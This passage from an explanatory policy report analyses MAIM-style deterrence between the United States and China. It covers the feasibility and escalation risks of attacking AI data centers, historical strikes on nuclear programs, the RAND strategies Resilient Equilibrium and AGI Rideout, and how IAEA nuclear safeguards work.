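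Staying well clear of an uncertain limit is also easier when there is little to gain by approaching it. A country loses almost nothing by leaving a foreign power grid alone, but AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate as much of their research as they can. To stay below an unclear trigger, they would have to give up some of the most valuable uses of AI. They might do so if they thought an attack was likely, and the ambiguity would then slow the race. If they thought an attack was unlikely, they would keep automating and learn where the limit was only after crossing it.

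### Is a long period of uncertainty worse than a short one?

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a slow AI race may be more dangerous than a fast one, although most people who worry about a race want it to slow down. Her reason is that uncertainty about a rival's abilities and intentions does more to cause wars than the abilities themselves. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. When states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst, and striking early can seem rational. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers understood each other poorly.

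Kreps therefore favors fast progress that rivals can see. She assumes that governments can observe things like test results and the amount of computing power in use, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. She also expects AGI itself to help by forecasting how a crisis might unfold and how each side would interpret the other's moves.

Brundage argues in the same collection that the danger is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Mazarr expects gradual progress to calm governments, since neither side would face sudden defeat.

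The earlier figures partly support Kreps. If each quarterly assessment has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 72% over three years but only 34% over one year. However, slower progress also gives governments time to check. If they acted only when a second, independent source agreed, the rate would fall to 1% per assessment, and the chance of a false alarm over three years would be about 11%. If fast progress were visible enough to achieve the same 1% rate, the chance over one year would be about 4%. In this example, greater visibility reduces the risk of a false alarm more than faster progress does.

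Kreps recognizes that visibility is the difficult part, because a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage. She thinks China might decide that secrecy gives it an edge, and she proposes building transparency in small, verifiable steps. Under MAIM, a state would have another reason to refuse to disclose its progress, because the information could help its rivals decide when to attack and what to hit.

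## Attacking data centers: feasibility and escalation

Yudkowsky's 2023 article and MAIM both involve bombing data centers, and people often confuse the two. Yudkowsky wanted states to enforce a moratorium. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the members should fear a breach of the moratorium more than an armed conflict, and should be ready to bomb the data center. MAIM needs no agreement, and bombing comes near the top of its escalation ladder.

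Attacking data centers to enforce a treaty would often be easier than attacking them under MAIM. If the United States and China both belonged to the treaty, a violator would probably be a weaker country with only a few large sites, and it would have trouble replacing its losses because the members would control chip sales. The members could also say in advance exactly what they would bomb. These advantages mostly disappear if the violator is a great power. If China left the treaty and began a forbidden training run, the United States would have to destroy the same targets as under MAIM and fear the same nuclear weapons, though it would probably have more allies.

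In an August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes makes a proposal that resembles MAIM but has a different aim. He wants the US government to consider bombing Chinese data centers to stop China from reaching AGI, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). He would not have the United States stop its own work on AGI. He considers bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, thinks striking data centers because of how China might use them later would be reckless.

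### How many sites would an attacker have to hit?

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, stress that large data centers are hard to protect and that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile.

They disagree partly because they have different goals in mind. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might well require hitting hundreds of targets, but stopping its most advanced project might require hitting only a few. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* puts the largest training clusters at more than 100,000 GPUs and predicts that a single training run will soon need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. Few sites can supply that much. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated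 that the largest operating data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts for its computers.

Even so, Colossus 2 has only a small share of the world's AI computing power. It could run about 730,000 H100 chips at 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips, the figure Scher and Thiergart use. That would be roughly 4% of the world's approximately 20 million advanced AI chips, if all the chips were alike.

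China's large data centers are much smaller than American ones. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. An American attack would therefore destroy less capacity per site, although China also has less to lose.

How many sites an attacker would have to hit also depends on whether the surviving ones could take over the work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a company could move its training to another facility, and that new methods make it easier to train a model across several sites. If those methods work well enough, an attacker trying to stop one project might have to hit most of the hundreds of targets Mazarr has in mind. AI researchers are better placed to judge how well the methods will work, and military specialists to judge whether an air force could reach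 that many targets.

An attacker could also try to cut off supplies. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on the security of a national AI effort, notes that factories in Taiwan do most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips, and that moving this work to the United States would take years. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) adds copper, optical components and the steel used in power transformers as weak points. An attacker would have far fewer targets to hit in these supply chains than if it went after data centers. But attacking factories in Taiwan would hurt chip buyers worldwide, and could start the war over Taiwan that American and Chinese planners fear.

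### How long would the damage last?

An AI industry that is growing fast can replace its losses quickly, as long as new chips keep arriving. Suppose a country's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and an attack destroys a fraction f of it without interrupting deliveries. The country returns to its earlier level after

log₂(1 + f) years.

When a country's stock of chips doubles every year, the next year's deliveries equal everything it already has. If an attack destroys half the stock, recovery therefore takes about seven months. Recovery takes 11 months if the attack destroys 90%, and only a year if it destroys everything.

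The calculation assumes that the country has somewhere to put the new chips. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) estimates that the shell of a very large data center takes 18 to 24 months to build and that getting enough power is increasingly the main constraint. Losing buildings and grid connections could therefore set the country back more than losing chips, unless other sites were nearly finished. The attack would delay the country longest if it also stopped new chips from arriving, so the supply chain matters a great deal to the case for sabotage.

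Bombing a data center also does not destroy the model if copies of its weights exist elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that someone can compress a single copy and smuggle it out. Abecassis notes in his essay for MIRI that developers save copies during training, so an attack halfway through may destroy only the work since the last save.

An attack is therefore most effective before the dangerous model exists. Once the model exists, the attacker has to deprive the owner of the chips needed to run it, which is harder. Modern War Institute estimates that serving a finished model to users takes about half as much power as a training facility, and the owner could divide that work among many sites.

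A rival could steal the model's weights instead of destroying the data center. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that theft is a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That makes sense if the main danger is domination by one state, but theft makes loss of control more likely, because a second government would then have a system that may be uncontrollable.

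Protecting the weights from theft can also make an AI project easier to bomb. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing against a race to superintelligence, warns that strict security would probably require extreme centralization, which would leave the project more exposed to a single military attack. Spreading the project across many sites would prevent an enemy from bombing it all at once but give spies more places to get in.

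### What strikes on nuclear programs achieved

States have attacked nuclear programs several times, with mixed results. None of the countries attacked in these four cases had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

| Attack | What it destroyed | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981: Israeli airstrike | A French-built reactor that had not started operating | Disputed | Began a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb, which the 1991 Gulf War ended |
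| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007: Israeli airstrike | An undeclared reactor, apparently built with North Korean help | Apparently permanent | Cleared the site, denied that it had held a reactor and did not retaliate |
| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2009 and 2010: malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel | About 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz | From very little to two years | Replaced the centrifuges, enriched more uranium and built up its own hacking forces |
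| Iran, June 2025: Israeli and American airstrikes | Much of the enrichment program, at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | From a few months (an early US intelligence assessment) to about two years (the Pentagon) | Fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and suspended cooperation with the IAEA |

Yudkowsky cited Osirak as a precedent, but historians disagree about whether the raid helped. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. An attack on a data center could similarly lead a government that had left AI to private companies to take over the work, hide it and give it a military purpose.

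Syria is the most encouraging precedent for such strikes. The program depended on one building and on foreign help that Syria could not easily replace. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. A small country with one large data center full of imported chips might be in much the same position. China, which makes its own chips and has many skilled engineers, would probably recover, as Iran did after Stuxnet, but faster.

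Even a successful cyberattack may destroy little of its target. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects an attack on AI chips to be similarly limited, because different organizations run different kinds of hardware in different places and could switch off the power once they noticed something was wrong.

The 2025 strikes did far more damage but did not settle the matter, since the United States and Iran were at war again by March 2026.

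The nearest precedents for bombing China are attacks that the United States and the Soviet Union considered in the 1960s. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964, but decided against it. In 1969, during a border conflict between China and the Soviet Union, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on those facilities. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though its nuclear arsenal was enormous and China's was still small. China's arsenal is now much larger, so an attack on its data centers would be riskier than either of those attacks would have been.

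### Data centers in the 2026 Iran war

States have already begun to attack data centers in wartime. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The flyingpenguin blog post *Datacenters Are America's National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones* calls this the first time military action disrupted a major American technology company's data center. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported American military and intelligence networks. At the end of March, Iran named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets.

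Amazon divides each region into several "availability zones" so that if one fails, the others can take over. The attack took down two of the three zones in the Emirates together. According to flyingpenguin, the usual backups failed because their designers had planned for independent failures. An enemy can hit several sites on the same day, so backups designed for accidents may not survive an attack.

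The United States seems to have attacked data centers too. The Washington Times (2026) cites analysts who say both countries hit them in the Persian Gulf region. One attack early in the war struck a data center that processed banking transactions, reportedly including most of the Revolutionary Guards' pay. The Guards reportedly threatened to hit the Stargate AI data center in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

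These attacks support the claim that data centers are fragile, since cheap drones put several out of service. They are weaker evidence that a state could stop a rival's AI project. The sites were close to Iran, and Iran attacked them to hurt an enemy it was already fighting. Stopping a rival's AI project could mean hitting distant, well-defended sites in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia during peacetime.

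But the war may have changed what governments consider normal. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that launching missiles at data centers was "beyond the pale", while training AI was seen as legitimate. Such strikes are less taboo now, at least in wartime. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that AI facilities could be attacked in a war unrelated to AI, such as one over Taiwan. A country that lost its data centers in such a war would fall behind in AI even if its enemy had not intended it.

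### How a limited attack could lead to nuclear war

The strategist Herman Kahn made the escalation ladder famous in *On Escalation* (1965). His ladder had 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Recognizable limits between rungs, such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons, make it easier for states to stop escalating.

The escalation ladder is less useful when two governments disagree about which rung they are on. The Pentagon's cloud and command networks rely on some of the same commercial power and servers as private industry, and FPRI concludes that the boundary between civilian computing and military command has effectively vanished. A Chinese attack meant only to stop an AI company could therefore look to Washington like the first step in disabling US forces. If the attack used long-range missiles, radar operators could not tell whether the warheads were nuclear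 or conventional.

A state could still threaten such an attack without being ready to start a nuclear war deliberately. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." A threat to commit national suicide over a data center is hard to believe, but a threat to take a step that might get out of hand is easier to believe. The other side then has to decide whether to share that risk or back down.

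For example, suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival won the AI race and 1,000 in a nuclear war. It would not accept certain nuclear war to stop its rival. But if an airstrike was sure to stop the project and had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss from war would be 50, so the government might order the strike. At a 20% chance, the expected loss would be 200, so it would not strike.

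The risk of nuclear war accumulates with each attack. Suppose each act of sabotage has a 2% chance of causing one. The expected loss from each act is only 20, but after 20 acts the chance of war is about 33%, if the risks are independent. A state could judge each act worthwhile and still end up taking a total risk it would never have accepted all at once.

Leaders also may not know how much risk they are taking. Johnson (2023) writes in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that AI-powered false-flag cyberattacks, fake news and deepfakes have made nuclear threats in the war in Ukraine more dangerous. In a crisis over a data center, a forged video of mass casualties could make the victim retaliate harder than the attacker expected.

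MAIM's proponents want data centers far from cities, which would reduce the harm from an attack but may also make an attack more tempting. They may not have considered this second effect. Mueller notes that a state can instead place likely targets near civilians, which makes a strike look more likely to escalate and the state's threat to retaliate more believable.

### Why small attacks are the hardest to deter

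Nuclear weapons deter very large attacks much better than small ones. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* traces this idea to the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely. In 1961, Glenn Snyder developed it into what scholars call the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to launch smaller attacks.

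Mueller applies similar reasoning to AI. America's nuclear and conventional forces may do much to deter a large attack on its data centers, but no enemy would expect a nuclear response to an attack below some threshold, and nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies. A threat of smaller punishment is more credible but may not be enough to deter an attack. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI sector may also fail, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly give up some of its AI capacity if its rival lost more.

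Punishing an attacker is even harder when the attacker is anonymous. Mueller writes that no country could bomb American data centers without being identified, because the United States has good sensors and few states have the means. Sabotage through a hacker, a corrupt employee or a faulty part is much harder to trace to a government.

Good defenses do not entirely solve the problem. As Mueller notes, making an attack likely to fail deters it only if the attacker would lose a lot by trying, and some attacks put very little at risk. Suppose success is worth 100 to the attacker. If an airstrike carries an expected loss of 50, including from possible retaliation, it is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of success. A cyberattack with an expected loss of 1 is worthwhile at any chance above 1%. Strong security might therefore considerably reduce the damage from such attacks without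 deterring attempts.

Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may have limited effects, which makes them less attractive to a state that needs to stop a project altogether. They can still cause a larger war if the victim finds out, and he urges governments not to attack secretly unless they are prepared for exposure.

Better security can therefore increase the risk of escalation. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that once a country has hardened its AI projects against cyberattack, a rival that wants to stop them may have only missiles left, and using missiles risks nuclear war. The rival might give up, which would be the best result of good security. But if it believed that losing the race meant losing its independence, it might launch a missile attack because hardening had removed its less violent options.

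Mueller sees less of a dilemma in getting better at tracing attacks. He considers this plainly desirable because it would make retaliation more credible and mistaken retaliation less likely.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assumed that rapid progress toward AGI would continue and examined its political effects. They identified what increases or reduces pressure for preventive war, then used three scenarios to consider how that pressure might lead to an attack. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and reached the same conclusion in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

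They also found that a state that already had AGI was more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly than a rival was to attack to prevent one. MAIM concentrates on the second case, in which a state that is behind attacks the leader. The leader may be more dangerous because it knows what its AI can do, and AGI might also make its attacks more likely to succeed. The state that is behind would have to risk war with a stronger opponent based on a forecast. The low absolute probability of such attacks is only partly reassuring, because the resulting war could be nuclear.

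What leaders believe about AI could also affect whether they attack. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarized the RAND finding as a trap for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that powerful AI will transform the world, they may make a preventive attack more likely, but if they say nothing, leaders will be unprepared. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish translation of another study's abstract, says that uncertainty could make pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure.

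Other methods give less comforting results, at least for sabotage short of war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models the race as a series of mathematical games. When the players choose only once, the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. This fits the tabletop exercises Abecassis described, in which secret sabotage was common. When Root added shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and misaligned AI, conditions for cooperation could emerge.

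Players have gone further in other exercises. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which countries losing the race to superintelligence regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Planners can use games like this to find options they have overlooked, but not to estimate how often real governments would choose war, because players know that nobody will die and the organizers have told them that superintelligence is coming.

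Real leaders might not see the race that way. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Bombing American data centers would then destroy the research China was hoping to exploit. But he also notes that Japan chose a disastrous war in 1941 partly out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

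## What deterrence specialists propose instead

Deterrence scholars at RAND who reject MAIM have published three alternatives for how the United States and China could reach superintelligence without a war. Karl Mueller's 2025 paper lists options for averting attacks. Michael Mazarr proposed a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium in February 2026, and David Frelinger and Mueller proposed the AGI Rideout strategy that April. All three try to keep the peace largely by making an attack on an AI project pointless, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects staying easy to attack.

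The idea comes from the early Cold War. In the early 1950s, American bombers sat on a fairly small number of bases, and a surprise attack could have destroyed many of them on the ground. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND argued that deterrence depended on how many weapons would survive an attack, not on how many the country owned. The United States later put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, which gave it a secure second strike and let it wait when a warning was ambiguous. Frelinger and Mueller write that they took inspiration from the developments that stabilized the superpower rivalry, and the shift to survivable forces is the clearest example of those developments.

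### Mueller's three approaches

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three approaches, which he calls "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward". A state can protect itself by making an attack likely to fail. It can shoot down missiles, disguise or harden its facilities, and keep spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. It can also preempt an attack by destroying the rival's means of carrying it out. Threatening retaliation gives the rival more to lose than to gain from attacking. Reassurance gives the rival less reason to attack, for example through joint projects between American and Chinese companies or more openness about American intentions.

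A state pays for protection up front, even if nobody was planning to attack. Partial protection may also achieve little, because if a company guards its data centers against missiles but not its engineers against bribery, an attacker can bribe the engineers. Threats may be cheaper, since the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China, but they work only if China believes them. Specifying what would trigger a response makes a threat more believable, though it also shows a rival how far it can safely go. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the rival behaves well.

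These approaches often conflict. A state can't fully protect its AI projects and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology reduces suspicion but may help the rival attack, and weapons meant for retaliation can look like preparations for a first strike. Mueller therefore favors measures that avoid these conflicts, such as getting better at tracing attacks. He also wants American officials to look for weaknesses by playing the attacker, to talk with China about shared risks, and to stop exaggerating AGI's military importance. He admits that officials have much less influence on that last point than companies, which attract investment by making dramatic claims.

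Mueller offers a menu of options, which is hard to prove wrong but leaves others to make the hardest choice, between protection and vulnerability. He doubts that the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, because the industry is large, has a lot of duplication and belongs to private companies. His options also depend on governments having enough time. He did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought it would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. If it comes sooner, governments may have to rely mostly on threats and promises, which they can make much faster than they can rebuild an industry.

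### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr favors Resilient Equilibrium, under which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, learn as much as it could about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part of the plan is resilience. The AI industry would hide, disperse, harden and defend its facilities, while the rest of society would greatly improve its cybersecurity, protect its infrastructure and practice working through disruptions.

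Mazarr emphasizes society so heavily because he expects a series of separate dangers rather than one sudden shift in power. A terrorist might use AI to invent a pathogen, or criminals might use it to attack a power grid. Bombing Chinese data centers would do little to prevent such attacks, which China has its own reasons to fear.

His plan does well on one of the tests Abecassis applied to MAIM in his essay for MIRI: both sides must be able to recognize the trigger. A missile strike on a data center is unmistakable, and a state can easily avoid launching one. The victim of covert sabotage, by contrast, may not know that anyone attacked it.

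Mazarr's advice that the United States hide parts of its AI industry also conflicts with his advice that it learn as much as possible about China's. If China follows the same advice, each side will know less about the other. Neither could then be sure it was keeping up, so each would have reason to speed up. Mazarr criticized MAIM because intelligence on AI progress would be unreliable, and his own strategy could make it less reliable. However, a false alarm would do less harm under his plan than under MAIM, since neither country would intend to respond by attacking.

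Much of the resilience he wants does not exist yet. In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that no US government office is in charge of extending deterrence to threats against AI.

Another RAND researcher argues that resilience could bring a country more than it gives up to achieve it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so he judges a country's success by how much of AI's benefit remains after subtracting the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later, gains the same amount each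 year and loses only 20. Its total net gain matches the first country's eight years after the first one started. Jackson concentrates on futures between abundance and catastrophe, and the argument would not help a country whose rival had used its two-year lead to dominate it.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes, and to keep as many options as possible for afterward. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down. Like Mazarr, they would make the AI industry more resilient. They would also develop counters to a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as these appear. Fearon similarly argues that a state threatened by better submarine detection can respond with decoys and new hiding places.

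*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique on a blog, gives more detail on the plan. According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller reject an all-out race because it relies on too many assumptions at once. The United States would have to reach AGI first, benefit quickly and keep its advantage, while rivals refrained from attacking and society coped with the disruption. If these five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be only 33%.

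Rideout also depends on four assumptions: countermeasures will arrive in time, companies will accept the cost of protection, China will see American hardening as defensive, and nobody can make a decisive leap. If each independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 41%, which is not much better. But some of Rideout's failures would be milder. If companies refused to pay for hardening, for example, the United States would be more exposed but would not necessarily have lost anything yet.

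Whether the assumption about countermeasures holds depends on how fast each side moves. If a rival needs three years to field a new weapon, and the United States notices after six months and needs two years to counter it, the countermeasure is ready six months early. If superior AI lets the rival field the weapon in one year, and the United States notices after two months but still needs two years, the countermeasure is 14 months late. Rideout therefore works best for a country close to the front of the race, even though it is not a strategy for winning.

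The blog also sees a contradiction in Frelinger and Mueller doubting that a state can tell when its rival is approaching AGI while proposing a national intelligence center to spot dangerous military uses of AI. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a fleet of submarine-hunting drones leaves far more physical evidence than an AI doing research, and a mistake about the drones would waste money on an unnecessary countermeasure rather than start a war.

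The critique is more convincing on cost. It quotes Frelinger and Mueller calling Rideout "relatively low-cost", although the plan includes redundant facilities, hardening and new agencies. Mueller's own 2025 paper says many defenses are expensive and companies may resist paying for them.

### Does hardening stabilize?

In September 2025, before Mazarr and Frelinger published their plans, MAIM proponents Hendrycks and Khoja argued that protecting AI projects too well would be dangerous, because an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation.

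Both sides can cite the Cold War, when many strategists thought that protecting missiles was stabilizing and protecting cities destabilizing. Hardened missile silos preserved a country's ability to retaliate but did not shield it from retaliation. A country with well-defended cities might think it could attack and survive the retaliation.

A data center fits neither category well. It adds little to a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, which submarines and missiles already provide. Hardening it protects the country's progress in AI. This removes a tempting target and poses little threat to rivals if that progress brings gradual gains they can match. But if it brings the power to dominate everyone else, a hardened data center is more like a protected first-strike weapon. Rivals that cannot destroy the data center also cannot use force to stop an AI there that nobody controls.

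The earlier numbers show both effects. A state stood to lose 100 if its rival won and 5 if it attacked, and an attack had a 50% chance of success. It therefore attacked once it was more than 10% sure that its rival was about to win. If hardening cuts the chance of success to 10%, the state attacks only when it is more than 50% sure. Hardening would therefore prevent many attacks based on false alarms, but if the rival really was about to win, an attack would fail nine times out of ten.

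The period before the defenses are finished may be the most dangerous. Suppose the worried state will know for certain in a year whether its rival is about to win, and could still attack in time. If the data centers stay vulnerable, waiting is always better, because the state avoids attacking by mistake. But if hardening will cut an attack's chance of success from 50% to 10% during that year, attacking now is better once the state is more than about 11% sure that its rival is about to win. At 15%, for example, attacking now is worth 2.5 on average, while waiting is worth 6.75 if the data centers stay vulnerable and 0.75 if the rival hardens them.

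Hardening is thus safest early in a race, while neither government fears imminent defeat. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing fears this today. Later, the construction could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Moving AI projects to new sites would also take years.

Putting some of the data centers in allied countries would make them harder to destroy all at once, but the host countries would share the danger. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

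AI safety writers have another reason to be wary. Oscar Delaney's essay for IAPS advises people who would rather see an American race than MAIM to support hardened data centers, training spread across many sites, credible threats of retaliation, and commitments meant to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it. These recommendations closely resemble Resilient Equilibrium, so in Delaney's terms Mazarr has designed a race that is less likely to end in war. Anyone who thinks superintelligence itself is the main danger will find that inadequate, although Mazarr does include work on AI alignment and control in his resilience program.

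### If progress is sudden

Resilient Equilibrium assumes gradual, uneven progress, which Mazarr expects partly because he thinks superintelligence will need new kinds of models. He grants that a sudden threshold could change how both governments think, but says his strategy would still have "shock absorbers".

Uneven progress can include abrupt jumps in particular fields, as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed, so it is less reassuring than he suggests. A similar jump in the ability to find submarines would affect stability far more than slow progress in medicine would.

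The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that a huge first-mover advantage would replace the nuclear stalemate with a race. It describes a "suicide region", in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but fear a rival's AGI even more. Each has reason to launch an unfinished system before the other does. Hardened data centers would not remove that incentive, because the governments fear losing the race rather than being bombed.

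Even so, Resilient Equilibrium does not depend entirely on gradual progress. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, a country that suddenly fell behind could lose a great deal of influence but still prevent its own conquest. The strategy fails most badly if progress is sudden and also ends nuclear deterrence, the scenario that motivates MAIM.

### Can a racing state promise restraint?

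Mazarr wants the United States to show that it will not use superior AI to subjugate others. Hendrycks and Khoja think such assurances are worthless, and say Russia would take no comfort in an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest, who both work at AI governance institutes, reply in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that this view overlooks the possibility of deliberately building trust. They cite Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller among earlier writers on restraint.

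They find the problem very hard if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. A country's behavior while others can punish it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they can't, and its leaders or their aims may change. Making sacrifices to show good faith does not help much, because a government that secretly planned to dominate others would willingly make the same sacrifices to avoid being attacked first. A penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate others could work, such as the loss of assets held in escrow, but it would have to be enormous. If a state values domination at 100 and forfeits 20, it still gains 80.

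A stronger option is to give up the ability to dominate. Patell and Guest suggest that developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. However, developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and foreign governments would struggle to verify that a model would refuse. A model that refused to help dominate other countries might still help design a successor that would. Delaney has a similar idea but thinks the United States may not want to restrict itself that much.

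The problem becomes easier when rivals are uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI could give any country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the country to get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to crush China. Multiplied together, these give a 15% chance that China would be crushed, which is above the 10% threshold for attacking in the earlier example. If American restraint lowered only the last figure, from 60% to 30%, the total would fall to 7.5% and China would not attack, even though it would still see a substantial chance that the promise was false. Patell and Guest add that a promise may need to hold only until the rival catches up.

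The promise not to attack AI projects would be easier to believe if American analysts such as Stokes stopped suggesting such attacks. Hardening could help, because China would not have to trust the promise if American attacks would probably fail. The promise could also conflict with a treaty such as MIRI's draft, which allows members to disrupt a forbidden project. The United States and China could not join it without making an exception to any general promise to leave each other's AI projects alone.

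## An IAEA for AI: what nuclear inspectors measure

Any treaty limiting AI would need someone to check whether its members comply, and many proposals give that job to a body like the IAEA. Whether such a body could do it depends on what nuclear inspectors do, which is mostly to measure nuclear material and compare the results with what governments have declared.

### How safeguards work

Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including any it fails to declare. It then tells the agency what material it has, where the material is and how its facilities work. According to the agency's safeguards glossary, a state has to provide preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors use the design to choose where to take measurements.

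The operator of each facility keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. It periodically measures everything on site and reports an itemized list, and the IAEA checks whether the figures balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

The result is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, its accounts can be wrong by 80 kg without any theft. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record what happens between visits.

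Inspectors visit to count items, weigh them and take samples. They can learn a lot without checking everything. Suppose a state has replaced 10 of its 100 fuel assemblies with dummies. An inspector who tests seven at random has about a 53% chance of finding at least one dummy. The IAEA hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states from cheating.

These checks work best on material that a state has declared. In 1993 the IAEA began a program to get better at finding what states had left out of their declarations, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear activities, such as uranium mining, and gives inspectors wider access. The agency can then check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

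In the last step, the IAEA judges the state as a whole. Krawec explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) that analysts compare the state's reports, inspectors' findings, and other information such as news reports and tips from other governments. They also work out how the state could get material for a bomb. If the state has an Additional Protocol in force and the analysts find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999. The conclusion is not proof, because it rests on finding no evidence to the contrary.

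### The significant quantity

The IAEA decides how much missing material matters using the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is enriched to 20% or more (highly enriched uranium) and 75 kg of uranium-235 if it is enriched to less than 20%.

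The IAEA estimated, for example, that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on June 13, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). This stockpile contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

Inspectors also need to know how quickly a state could turn diverted material into bomb components, because the shorter that time is, the more often they need to check. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

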